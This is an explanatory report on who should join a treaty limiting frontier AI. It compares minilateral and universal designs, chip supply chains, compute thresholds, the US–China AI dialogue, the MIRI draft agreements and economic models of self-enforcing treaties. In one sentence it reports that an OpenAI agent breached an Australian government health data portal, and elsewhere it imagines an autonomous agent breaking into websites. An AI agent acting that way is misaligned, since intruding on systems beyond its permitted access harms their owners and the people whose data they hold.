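# Few Parties or All States: Who Should Join a Treaty on Frontier AI

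## The choice between a few parties and all states

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. Governments have used treaties to limit nuclear testing, the trade in endangered species and the gases that damage the ozone layer. No treaty limits frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, though researchers and campaigners have drafted agreements that would. Anyone who wants such a treaty has to decide which states should belong to it. It could be a minilateral agreement, or club, made by a small group of states because they have the most influence over the issue, or a universal agreement, which any state may negotiate or join on the same terms. A treaty has to settle three things about participation, and the answers can differ.

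### Three questions about participation

The states that negotiate a treaty write its definitions, prohibitions and exceptions, and states that join later usually have to accept the text as it stands.

A state that wants to join a treaty it did not sign at the outset normally does so by accession, a formal declaration that it accepts the treaty. Some treaties let any state accede, while others require the consent of the existing parties or proof that the state meets some condition.

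A treaty also has to establish who will amend its text, judge whether a party has broken it and pay for inspectors once it is in force. Original parties, the states that negotiated the treaty and belonged to it from the start, sometimes keep privileges in these matters that states joining later cannot obtain.

"Club" and "universal" are the two ends of a range. If each question had only a narrow and a wide answer, there would be eight possible designs, and existing treaties use several of them. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, opened it to every state, and each kept a veto over amendments. Fifty governments negotiated the United Nations Charter in San Francisco, and nearly every state has since joined, but any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can still block the most important decisions. Under the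 Antarctic Treaty, a state that accedes gets a vote only while it does substantial research on the continent.

Keeping the questions apart also shows which of them an argument applies to. The wish for quick talks is a reason to limit how many states negotiate, but not a reason to keep other states from signing the treaty. Someone who worries that poor states will have no voice should care about how much influence they have under the treaty at least as much as whether they can join, since a state can be a party for decades without having any influence.

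### Which states can build frontier AI

No state alone has everything needed to train a frontier model: at least tens of thousands of advanced chips, data centres with enough electricity to run them, researchers who know how to use them, and a lot of money.

| What developers need | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|
| Designs for AI chips | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Google); China (Huawei) |
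| Factories for the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC), followed by South Korea (Samsung) |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML, the only commercial supplier) |
| Fast memory that sits beside the processor | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung); United States (Micron) |
| Silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals, coating machines | Japan |
| Large data centres | United States, then China; Gulf states are building more |
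| Researchers | United States and China, with strong groups in the United Kingdom, Canada and France |
| Money | US and Chinese technology companies; Gulf sovereign funds |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared this supply chain with that for nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chain have one to three. He concluded that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies. Extrapolating from the trend in computing power, he also projected that a training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-class chips (the H100 was Nvidia's leading chip when he was drafting) and five gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Belfield says his proposals would be much less relevant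 if that trend breaks.

The United States and China train the leading models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called them the "two AI superpowers" in May 2026, and Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes them similarly in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. But they aren't equals. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, from the company's second tier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent added that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, where he thought it was "probably many years behind". He is hardly a neutral judge, and a lag in chips doesn't show how far behind China's models are.

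The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan do not train models at the level of the two leaders, but each could slow everyone else down by withholding what it sells. There are therefore at least two ways to count "the few". The term could mean the two states that train frontier models, or the roughly six members needed to control the supply of chips as well. The larger group includes Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and whose participation China would resist. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", so drafters have worked around this problem before, but a treaty open to "all states" would not automatically let it join.

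### Compute thresholds

Most proposals to regulate frontier AI need a test for which systems count, and the common one is a compute threshold: a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For the usual kind of language model a good approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

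where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵, ten times lower, so it would cover the model in the example, though California's law would not. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Few organisations can do that, and a government has a fair chance of noticing those that try.

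Regulators would rather measure what a system can do, but Belfield explains that developers often learn a model's abilities only after they have trained or even released it, which is too late for a rule about training. A company can estimate compute beforehand, but compute is an imperfect stand-in for ability. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a developer who spreads training over many sites is harder to spot, so any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time.

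A treaty that prohibited training above a very high number of FLOP could have 190 parties but change the behaviour of companies in only two of them on the day it took effect. The other parties would be promising not to allow such training in the future. If the threshold were lower, more states would have something to give up by joining.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have no treaty on AI, but they have held talks on it intermittently since 2024. Their officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an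 intergovernmental dialogue, The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that month Xi visited Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks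 and benefits related to AI", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel "for AI incidents". According to the fact sheet, the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list doesn't include this. Asked about the term, the foreign ministry replied that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*.

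The quarrel over a name is probably harmless, but neither text defines an incident, which is more of a problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which events would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such events, and would then have to agree on how serious an event must be before one tells the other.

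The two governments also disagree about where their talks should lead, which bears directly on who would join a treaty. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the summit's results came out, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesman answered that China wants the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further and said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S.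 joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). That is close to the test-ban pattern, in which a few states draft a treaty and all may sign it, although Wang proposed no treaty.

The November exchange took place in a loose sense. Bessent announced on 10 November that the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. Afterwards Bessent told an interviewer they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account, by contrast, recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces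 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. When asked what the minimal safeguards he and Xi both favoured would be, Trump replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which relays the exchange from Reuters.

None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the Dialogue or the incident channel starting work. It is unclear whether the two governments count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised. Three days before that conversation, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

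### The case for each end

Those who favour a small agreement argue that if two states train the leading models, a bargain between them covers nearly all the conduct that a treaty would restrict. Another 190 delegations would bring objections and delay without bringing any more frontier training under control. Large negotiations take years, while the systems change within months. Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small, because an incident channel or a data centre inspection exposes secrets that a government might show to one rival under strict conditions but never to a full assembly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the modest results of September may already be close to the most that US–China relations can bear. If so, the realistic choice may be between a limited agreement between two states and no agreement. A small group could also draw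 others in later. Belfield proposes that only states which accept certified oversight of frontier AI should be allowed to import advanced chips, which would give outsiders a strong reason to accept the rules.

Those who favour an agreement among all states argue first that AI can harm countries left out of a smaller one. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, yet it has no seat in the US–China Dialogue. The two leaders also depend on other countries for their chips, so a bargain that ignores the suppliers would rely on cooperation they have not promised. Capability may spread, and a state that had no part in writing the rules has little reason to respect them when a company offers to build a data centre on its territory. Two founding states would probably write definitions that suit their own industries, and late joiners would find those definitions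 hard to change. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, so many governments are already choosing whose technology to rely on. On this view, they should help to write the limits before those choices become hard to reverse, even if the first text is weaker and takes longer.

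## What the draft AI agreements say about membership

Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that answer some of these questions. Two of the most detailed come from people at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025.

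The two drafts each have fifteen articles and share much of their wording. Parties to either would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. At that level, many states besides the United States and China would have something to give up. The drafts differ on who would govern.

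### A council of fifteen or a council of two

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The states that conclude the treaty; none named | United States and China, as the first council members |
| Assembly of all parties | Meets at least yearly, one vote each | None, apart from a review conference every three years |
| Executive council | 15 seats: five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, ten elected by region for two-year terms | United States and China, with room for more |
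| Council decisions | Majority for most matters, two-thirds for a few | Consensus |
| Budget | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members pay |
| Amendment | A third of parties must support considering it, then all must accept | Council consensus; other parties may only recommend |
| Exit | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips | The same |

The five permanent members of the 15-seat council have no veto, so the ten elected members could outvote them. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours on a change to the technical limits, a majority of those present and voting decides, and ten members make a quorum. Six states could therefore lower the permitted size of a training run for every party, even if the United States and China both voted against it. It seems unlikely that either government would sign an agreement with that rule.

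Amending the articles themselves would be far harder, because every party must accept an amendment. When the council recommends one, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but a single objection still defeats it. With 190 parties, the text would be almost impossible to change, so later members could hardly undo the influence of the states that wrote the first version.

In Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, the council circulates an amendment to all parties with an explanation, but can put it into effect by its own consensus alone. It must consider the other parties' recommendations but can reject them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it. States can agree on a different rule, so the clause would be lawful, but a government that joined would be promising to obey rules that two other governments would write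 later.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where someone suspects a violation. The 15-seat council could order one by majority, but the consensus rule in the two-member council would also let either government block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort through their intelligence services. The agreement's technical body would have to pass both of them everything it learned. The article names the two countries rather than council members, so a third state that won a council seat would not share this right without an amendment.

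### Why few states decide and many belong

The case for wide membership is that if a halt leaves anyone out, it may only change who reaches superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses about reaching today's frontier, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

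They give two reasons for keeping the number of decision-makers small. One is speed: the agreement is most responsive when few parties have to consent to a change. Speed matters because algorithms keep improving: on the estimate they cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold ability constant, the limit after *t* years would have to be

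10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP

which is about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. The agreement would also ban some research on algorithms, which should slow the decline but probably wouldn't stop it.

Speed is a weaker argument for a two-member council than it first appears. In both drafts, the director-general can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Fifteen members voting by majority could decide in a day or two, while two rivals who each hold a veto might never agree, in which case the looser limit would return.

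The other, more important reason is the power of the United States and China. No agreement would work without them, so it has to accommodate their interests, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of votes reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". They expect the two countries to bring in nearly all others through their influence, offers of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and, if necessary, sanctions.

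MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) uses wartime alliances to explain why two rivals might share control. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States fought the Axis together despite deep hostility between communists and capitalists, and more than forty other countries joined them. On this reasoning, a state qualifies for membership because it fears the same threat, whatever its form of government. But *The Coalition* concedes that such alliances last only as long as the threat, and that superintelligence isn't an external enemy in the way a hostile state is. A halt on AI might have to last for decades, and if it worked, members would have to keep believing in a danger they never saw.

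### How another state would join

Neither draft has an article on accession or on how many ratifications would bring the treaty into force. MIRI's *Summary* of the November 2025 paper describes a bilateral agreement "to be later joined by other nations". Article III makes every party a member of the coalition, but it doesn't specify whether a state could join by its own declaration or would need American and Chinese consent, or whether its chips would have to be monitored first.

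The omission creates a problem with deadlines. Both drafts require each party to gather its larger chip clusters into declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. A state that joined in the third year would already have missed the deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by counting from the day the convention takes effect for each state, and an AI treaty could easily do the same.

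Adding seats to the two-member council would be harder. Scher and colleagues anticipate adding states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but deliberately don't list them because they expect governments to bargain over seats. Article III also contains no procedure for adding a member. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, and amendments require council consensus, so each founder could apparently veto any new member. A new member would gain its own veto over everything else, which gives the founders a reason not to admit one. MIRI allows for the possibility that none is ever added, describing a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two. In the meantime, the council may invite selected parties to its deliberations. Like observers in other organisations, they could join the debate and see sensitive information but not vote.

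Membership would be demanding for a party without a seat. Any training run above 10²² FLOP in any member state would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either could refuse. Sixteen H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week, and a well-funded university laboratory may own a cluster of that size. A university in Brazil or France would need approval from two foreign governments for such a run. In the book's version, an international agency reviews the run instead, and the run counts as approved if the agency neither objects nor asks for more time within 30 days.

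Taiwan's case shows how much the missing entry clause matters. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan follow the rules without becoming a party, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan has declared itself bound by the NPT's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar arrangement for AI looks feasible, but Article I of their draft reserves AI chips, and the factories that could make them for dangerous uses, to parties. As written, the article would shut out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, so the drafters would need to add an exception.

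Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to the full agreement, as a hypothetical rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, then set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems. Other countries could adopt the same reporting formats before any treaty existed. The channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 resembles an early step on this path. States that had joined the reporting would at least know what they were signing up to, though the United States and China would still lead the negotiations over the binding limits.

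### Leaving and giving up the chips

A state may withdraw from either agreement if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have endangered its supreme interests. This wording comes from older arms-control treaties. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the departing state must cooperate with efforts to certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable every chip cluster above the limit of 16 H100 equivalents, along with assets such as advanced chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for going this far. They wanted a barrier to leaving because one departure could set off others, and because North Korea left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The agreement's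 provisions on force can still be applied to a state that leaves.

The exit rule makes the amendment rule riskier for parties outside the two-member council. If the council adopted an amendment that one of them considered intolerable, that country couldn't vote against it, and leaving would mean giving up the hardware on which much of its economy may by then depend. Governments would see this before joining, and some would stay out because of it.

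The rule probably would not bind the founders. A superpower that left in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips. The wording may also let it block the transfer. The chips have to go to control approved by the council, which acts by consensus, and a departing founder appears to remain a member during its notice period, so it could refuse to approve any destination. Scher and colleagues do mention stronger devices that would not rely on a departing member's cooperation: switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several parties renew their licences, or data centres located in third countries, which could seize them.

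### Starting from other groups of states

MIRI's two texts followed a series of proposals from 2023. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty whose parties would share the benefits of safe AI and run an emergency hotline. According to a survey by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the draft set its threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a single laboratory that member states would own jointly while banning the most advanced development everywhere else. Trager and colleagues wanted an international body to certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. A state would join by showing that its domestic regulation met the standard, and certified states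 would restrict certain imports from uncertified states.

Scholefield and colleagues then proposed their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The proposal is attractive because the network could start with existing institutes or similar bodies, which they list in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The list does not include China or any country in Africa or Latin America. If influence depended on having a capable institute, most states could sign the treaty but would have little part in applying it until they had built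 one.

A more recent proposal would begin without either superpower. It calls for a coalition of middle powers, states that can't compete in the race for superintelligence or stop it on their own. Members would adopt a set of limits and inspections, such as those in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's agreement, and restrict trade with countries that stayed outside. The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, members would have declared their willingness without taking on the agreement's burdens or provoking anyone. The drafters believe a coalition of that size would be large enough to exert real pressure.

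Different countries matter most for the GDP and population conditions. The European Union produces roughly 17 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates but has under 6 per cent of the world's people. A coalition of the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would easily meet the GDP condition but have less than 10 per cent of the world's population. To meet the population condition, it would need India, which has nearly 18 per cent, or several countries as populous as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. A group of rich democracies therefore could not bring the agreement into force alone. No single government could hold it up by refusing to ratify, because the thresholds do not require any particular state to join.

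Sceptics object that Washington could use threats or offers to induce members to leave early, one at a time. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also make governments slower to sign. The threshold determines when the coalition's duties begin, but not the terms on which the United States or China would eventually join. The drafters hope that each superpower will see an advantage in joining before the other. Both have so much to offer that they would surely ask for more voting power than an ordinary member.

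Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement, which exchanges chips for oversight, on the NPT. It depends on all the chip exporters taking part, since importers have no reason to comply if one supplier sells to everybody. Whoever certifies the oversight would in effect control membership, so the certifying body's voting rules would matter more than the list of original parties.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, chose his founding group by type of government. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply chain for AI, gain a lead and deny rivals the key inputs. It would offer the benefits of powerful AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support, until its adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. Scher and colleagues count this among the plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents".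 It would exclude China at the start, whereas they want China as a founder. Amodei's essay contains no draft clauses, so it leaves open who would judge whether a government was democratic enough, and whether a country that accepted the bargain later would get a vote or only a share of the benefits.

Some people still support starting with the strongest states, whatever their politics. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan, published in July, for a deal "between all major world powers", with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Someone would still have to decide which states count as major world powers.

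| Design | Who has to take part at the start | What a later member accepts or gains |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | No state named | Accepts monitoring by an international agency; may operate large chip clusters |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Accepts monitoring, with American and Chinese approval of larger training runs; may operate large chip clusters |
| Middle-power coalition | Any states with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Accepts limits and inspections; escapes trade restrictions |
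| Scholefield and colleagues | States with institutes able to oversee audits | Accepts audits above a compute threshold |
| Belfield | Exporters of advanced chips | Accepts certified oversight; may import chips |
| Amodei | Leading democracies | Supports the coalition's strategy; receives a share of AI's benefits |

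## Why agreements without an enforcer tend to stay small or shallow

The drafts rely on pressure, rewards or fear of superintelligence to get most states to join, because no court or police force can make an unwilling government do so. Such an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that it holds because no member gains by leaving. Economists have studied self-enforcing agreements since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution, where a country breathes cleaner air whether or not it helped to pay for it. A state that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself is a free rider. AI may create the same temptation to free ride, depending on what governments think the danger is.

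### Who stays in and who stays out

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, set two conditions for an agreement to form. It has to be profitable, meaning each member does better than it would with no agreement, and stable, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. They showed that groups meeting both conditions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

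A small example shows why. Suppose that ten equal states each decide whether to restrain themselves. Restraint costs a state 1 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 0.35. No state will do this alone, because it would pay 1 to get 0.35. If a group of *k* states agrees to do it together, the payoffs are

each member: 0.35 × *k* − 1

each outsider: 0.35 × *k*

A group of two would abandon restraint because each member would lose 0.30. In a group of three, each member gains 0.05, while each of the seven outsiders gains 1.05 without restraining itself. All three members stay, because if one left, the other two would no longer find restraint worthwhile and every state's gain would fall to zero. A fourth state won't join, because its gain would fall from 1.05 to 0.40. For the same reason, a group of four would shrink to three. The first member to leave would raise its gain from 0.40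 to 1.05, and the remaining three would continue without it.

A group of three is therefore the only stable one that cooperates. It produces a total gain of 7.5, nearly all of which goes to the outsiders. If all ten states took part, each would get 2.50, for a total of 25.

In this example, the stable group is always the smallest one whose members gain from restraint. Its size is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up. Large groups are therefore stable only when their members gain little from cooperating. If each state's restraint were worth only 0.11 to every state, members would gain only if all ten took part. All ten would then stay in, but each would gain just 0.10. If each state's restraint were worth 0.60, the stable group would shrink to two, although full cooperation would give every state 5.

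Drafters can also get all ten signatures by requiring less of each state. The result is a shallow agreement, which has many parties but changes their conduct little. For example, if a measure's burden on a state were 0.30 and its benefit to that state were 0.35, the measure would be worth taking alone. Every state could sign a treaty requiring it, and no state would behave any differently.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar result with two models. In both, when many countries share a resource, an agreement improves little on what they would do without one. The first model jointly determines how many states sign, what they promise and how the others respond. The second treats the agreement as an endlessly repeated game, in which states can punish a cheat by abandoning restraint for a while. Because this also hurts the punishers, they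 will be tempted to forgive the cheat and start again, so Barrett counted only agreements that the parties would have no reason to renegotiate after someone cheated.

States are not equal, of course, and their differences affect who pairs up with whom. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, analysed a case in which states can choose how much to restrain themselves instead of just whether to. A country acting alone counts only the damage to itself, so it sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. On average, the world's carbon price is then a fraction of the efficient price given by

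θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²

where each θ is one country's share of world output. For actual economies the sum is about 12 per cent.

Two countries that join forces each count the climate damage to both and raise their carbon price accordingly. As more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what any one of them would choose alone, and the temptation to leave grows. Nordhaus found that when countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. If countries differ only in size, they form pairs, the largest with the second largest and so on down. He suggested that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example. The AI dialogue between the same two governments would fit too, and there is no reason in the model to expect such a pair to grow without further inducements.

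Some economists conclude that negotiators should include only the countries that matter. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argued that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, but that splitting the UN climate talks into smaller blocs would not. It said emissions would fall even if the talks among the largest emitters broke up into two or three competing treaties. The equivalent list for frontier AI would be much shorter, at least for now.

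### Paying outsiders to join, or penalising them for staying out

Members could pay outsiders to join. In the ten-state example, a state that joins loses 0.65, the cost of restraint less its own share of the benefit. The three founders could pay each of the seven outsiders that amount. Each founder would pay about 1.52 but end up with 0.98 instead of 0.05. However, each founder would rather be one of the states receiving money. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments that members finance themselves can enlarge an agreement, even to include every country, but only if some members first commit to staying.

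Payments can also create new disputes. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that share a gain of 300 equally but can change the split by majority vote. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of the two a better deal, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. For this reason, Nordhaus left payments out of his proposal, apart from an exemption for the poorest countries. An AI treaty that promised members a share of AI's benefits would have the same problem unless it fixed the shares in advance.

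The alternative is to penalize states that stay out. The table shows payoffs in the ten-state example when each outsider faces either a fixed total penalty of 0.65 or a penalty of 0.1 from each member, so that the total grows with the group. Imposing a penalty is assumed not to lower members' own payoffs. An outsider gains by joining if a member's payoff in the next row down is higher than the outsider's payoff in the current row.

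| Members | Each member gets | Outsider, no penalty | Outsider, fixed penalty of 0.65 | Outsider, 0.1 from each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 1.45 | 2.45 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.80 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.15 | 3.15 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.50 | – | – | – |

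The fixed penalty exactly cancels the advantage of staying out. Once all ten states have joined, full membership is stable, but only barely, because a state that left would get the same 2.50. If the penalty were slightly larger, every outsider would prefer to join, whatever the size of the group.

The penalty that grows with membership is probably closer to a real trade measure, since being shut out of nine markets hurts more than being shut out of three. With this penalty, an outsider joins only once seven states are already members, so the agreement can settle at either three members or ten. A founding group of three would not grow, even though every member of a group of ten would be far better off and none would want to leave.

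Drafters can avoid this problem by delaying the obligations. If the treaty took effect only after eight states had ratified it, a state would lose nothing by signing early, and the penalty would be large enough to work from the first day. The proposed coalition of middle powers uses the same device with its condition of 20 per cent of world GDP and population.

An illustrative model from 2026 applies similar reasoning to AI developers. A developer that joins an international mechanism pays the cost of following the rules and runs some risk of a mistaken penalty. In return it gets benefits that grow with coverage, the share of frontier AI capacity that is both inside the mechanism and credibly verified. Joining pays only when coverage is greater than

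(cost of the rules + chance of a mistaken penalty × size of the penalty − value of joining at zero coverage) ÷ extra value at full coverage

With the model's figures this is (0.20 + 0.06 × 1.46 − 0) ÷ 0.80, or about 0.36, so a developer would stay out until the mechanism covered more than 36 per cent of frontier capacity. The figures are invented, so the 36 per cent is not evidence of where the real threshold lies. The model is still useful for two reasons. First, coverage measures capacity, so two states that host most of the leading developers could pass the threshold on the first day, while a hundred states that host none would add almost no coverage. Second, the model separates the problem of cheating from that of joining. A bigger penalty deters cheats but also scares off honest developers who fear a false accusation, a drawback that better detection avoids while still deterring cheats.

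### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus used data from the world economy to estimate how large a penalty would have to be. In his proposed club, every member keeps its carbon price at or above an agreed target and puts the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make non-members join, so it applies however cleanly the goods were made. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders in ozone-depleting chemicals, by contrast, covered only goods related to the treaty.

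His model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which cares only about its own economic welfare. He tested 44 versions of the club by combining four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. For each version, a computer program started with a set of members and switched randomly chosen regions in or out, keeping a change if all the regions that switched did better. This test is stricter than the one in the ten-state example because it also lets several states leave or join together. The program found a stable group for 38 of the 44 versions and cycled among similar-sized groups in the other six.

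In the worked case for the United States, the target price is $25 and all the other high-income countries are in the club. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion with a 4 per cent tariff. The whole difference comes from trade. As an outsider, it would lose $15.6 billion because of the tariffs that members charged, and as a member it would gain $36.7 billion from the tariffs it charged others. That $36.7 billion would disappear if every country joined, because there would be no outsiders left to charge.

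With no tariff, no region joined at any target price. With target prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains. But at $100 the club mostly failed. So many regions preferred to pay the tariff that the average carbon price at medium tariff rates was even lower than with the $50 target. The cost of meeting the target rises steeply with the target, while the cost of staying outside remains the same. A more demanding treaty therefore needs a heavier penalty, and that relationship probably matters more for AI than the dollar figures do. A halt to frontier training would require the leading states to give up what they regard as a large economic and military advantage, and they would hardly do that to avoid a tariff of a few per cent. Access to advanced chips, which Belfield proposes,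 might be a stronger inducement.

The regions that would have had to change most joined least often. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent, the United States in 70, China in 63, India in 53 and South Africa, whose economy produces a lot of carbon for its size, in 45. The equivalent risk for AI is a treaty that attracts many states without frontier developers but few with them.

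Nordhaus also ran the model with the original membership of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalty for outsiders. In every simulation, the group collapsed until no country was cutting emissions by more than served its own interest. Because the model assumes that governments are narrowly self-interested, this result is not independent evidence that self-interest caused Kyoto to fail.

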